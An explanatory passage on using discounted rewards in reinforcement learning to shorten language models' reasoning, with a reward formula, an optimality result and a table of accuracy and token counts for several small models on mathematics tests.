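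Discounting favors earlier rewards, which can be useful in itself. Language models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes time and computing power. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) used discounting to shorten this reasoning. A model earned γᴷ points for a correct answer, where K is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its reasoning, and nothing for a wrong answer.

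If a model answers correctly with probability p, and its correct solutions have an average length of L, its expected score for γ close to 1 is roughly

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

As γ approaches 1, the way of reasoning with the higher accuracy p is preferred, and length matters only between equally accurate ones. Ayoub and colleagues proved that a Blackwell-optimal plan has the highest possible accuracy and, among the plans with that accuracy, the shortest correct solutions on average.

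But γ may have to be very close to 1. Suppose a model can be right 90% of the time with 200 tokens of reasoning or 91% of the time with 400. The expected discounted reward is higher with 400 tokens only if γ is above about 0.999945.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four fairly small models on mathematics problems, with and without discounting. These are some of their results.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without discounting | Tokens with discounting |
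|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, grade-school problems | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, grade-school problems | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harder problems (MATH) | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 competition | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter in all 12 comparisons, and accuracy fell by more than half a point only once, for Phi-4 on the olympiad problems. The large accuracy gain on the AIME competition is weak evidence that shorter reasoning is better, because the test has only 30 problems and the gain amounts to fewer than two problems.

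When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response rather than only the reasoning, accuracy on the grade-school problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The models sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. A model could also learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so Ayoub and colleagues limited how far each update could move it from a recent version of itself.

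They chose γ by experiment, lowering it as far as they could without reducing accuracy during training. In a separate test with another small model, lower discount factors kept shortening the responses but eventually made more answers wrong. Here γ is a training setting, and the standard is still undiscounted accuracy. If someone chose a lower γ because they would accept a few more wrong answers in exchange for faster ones, it would describe a real preference.
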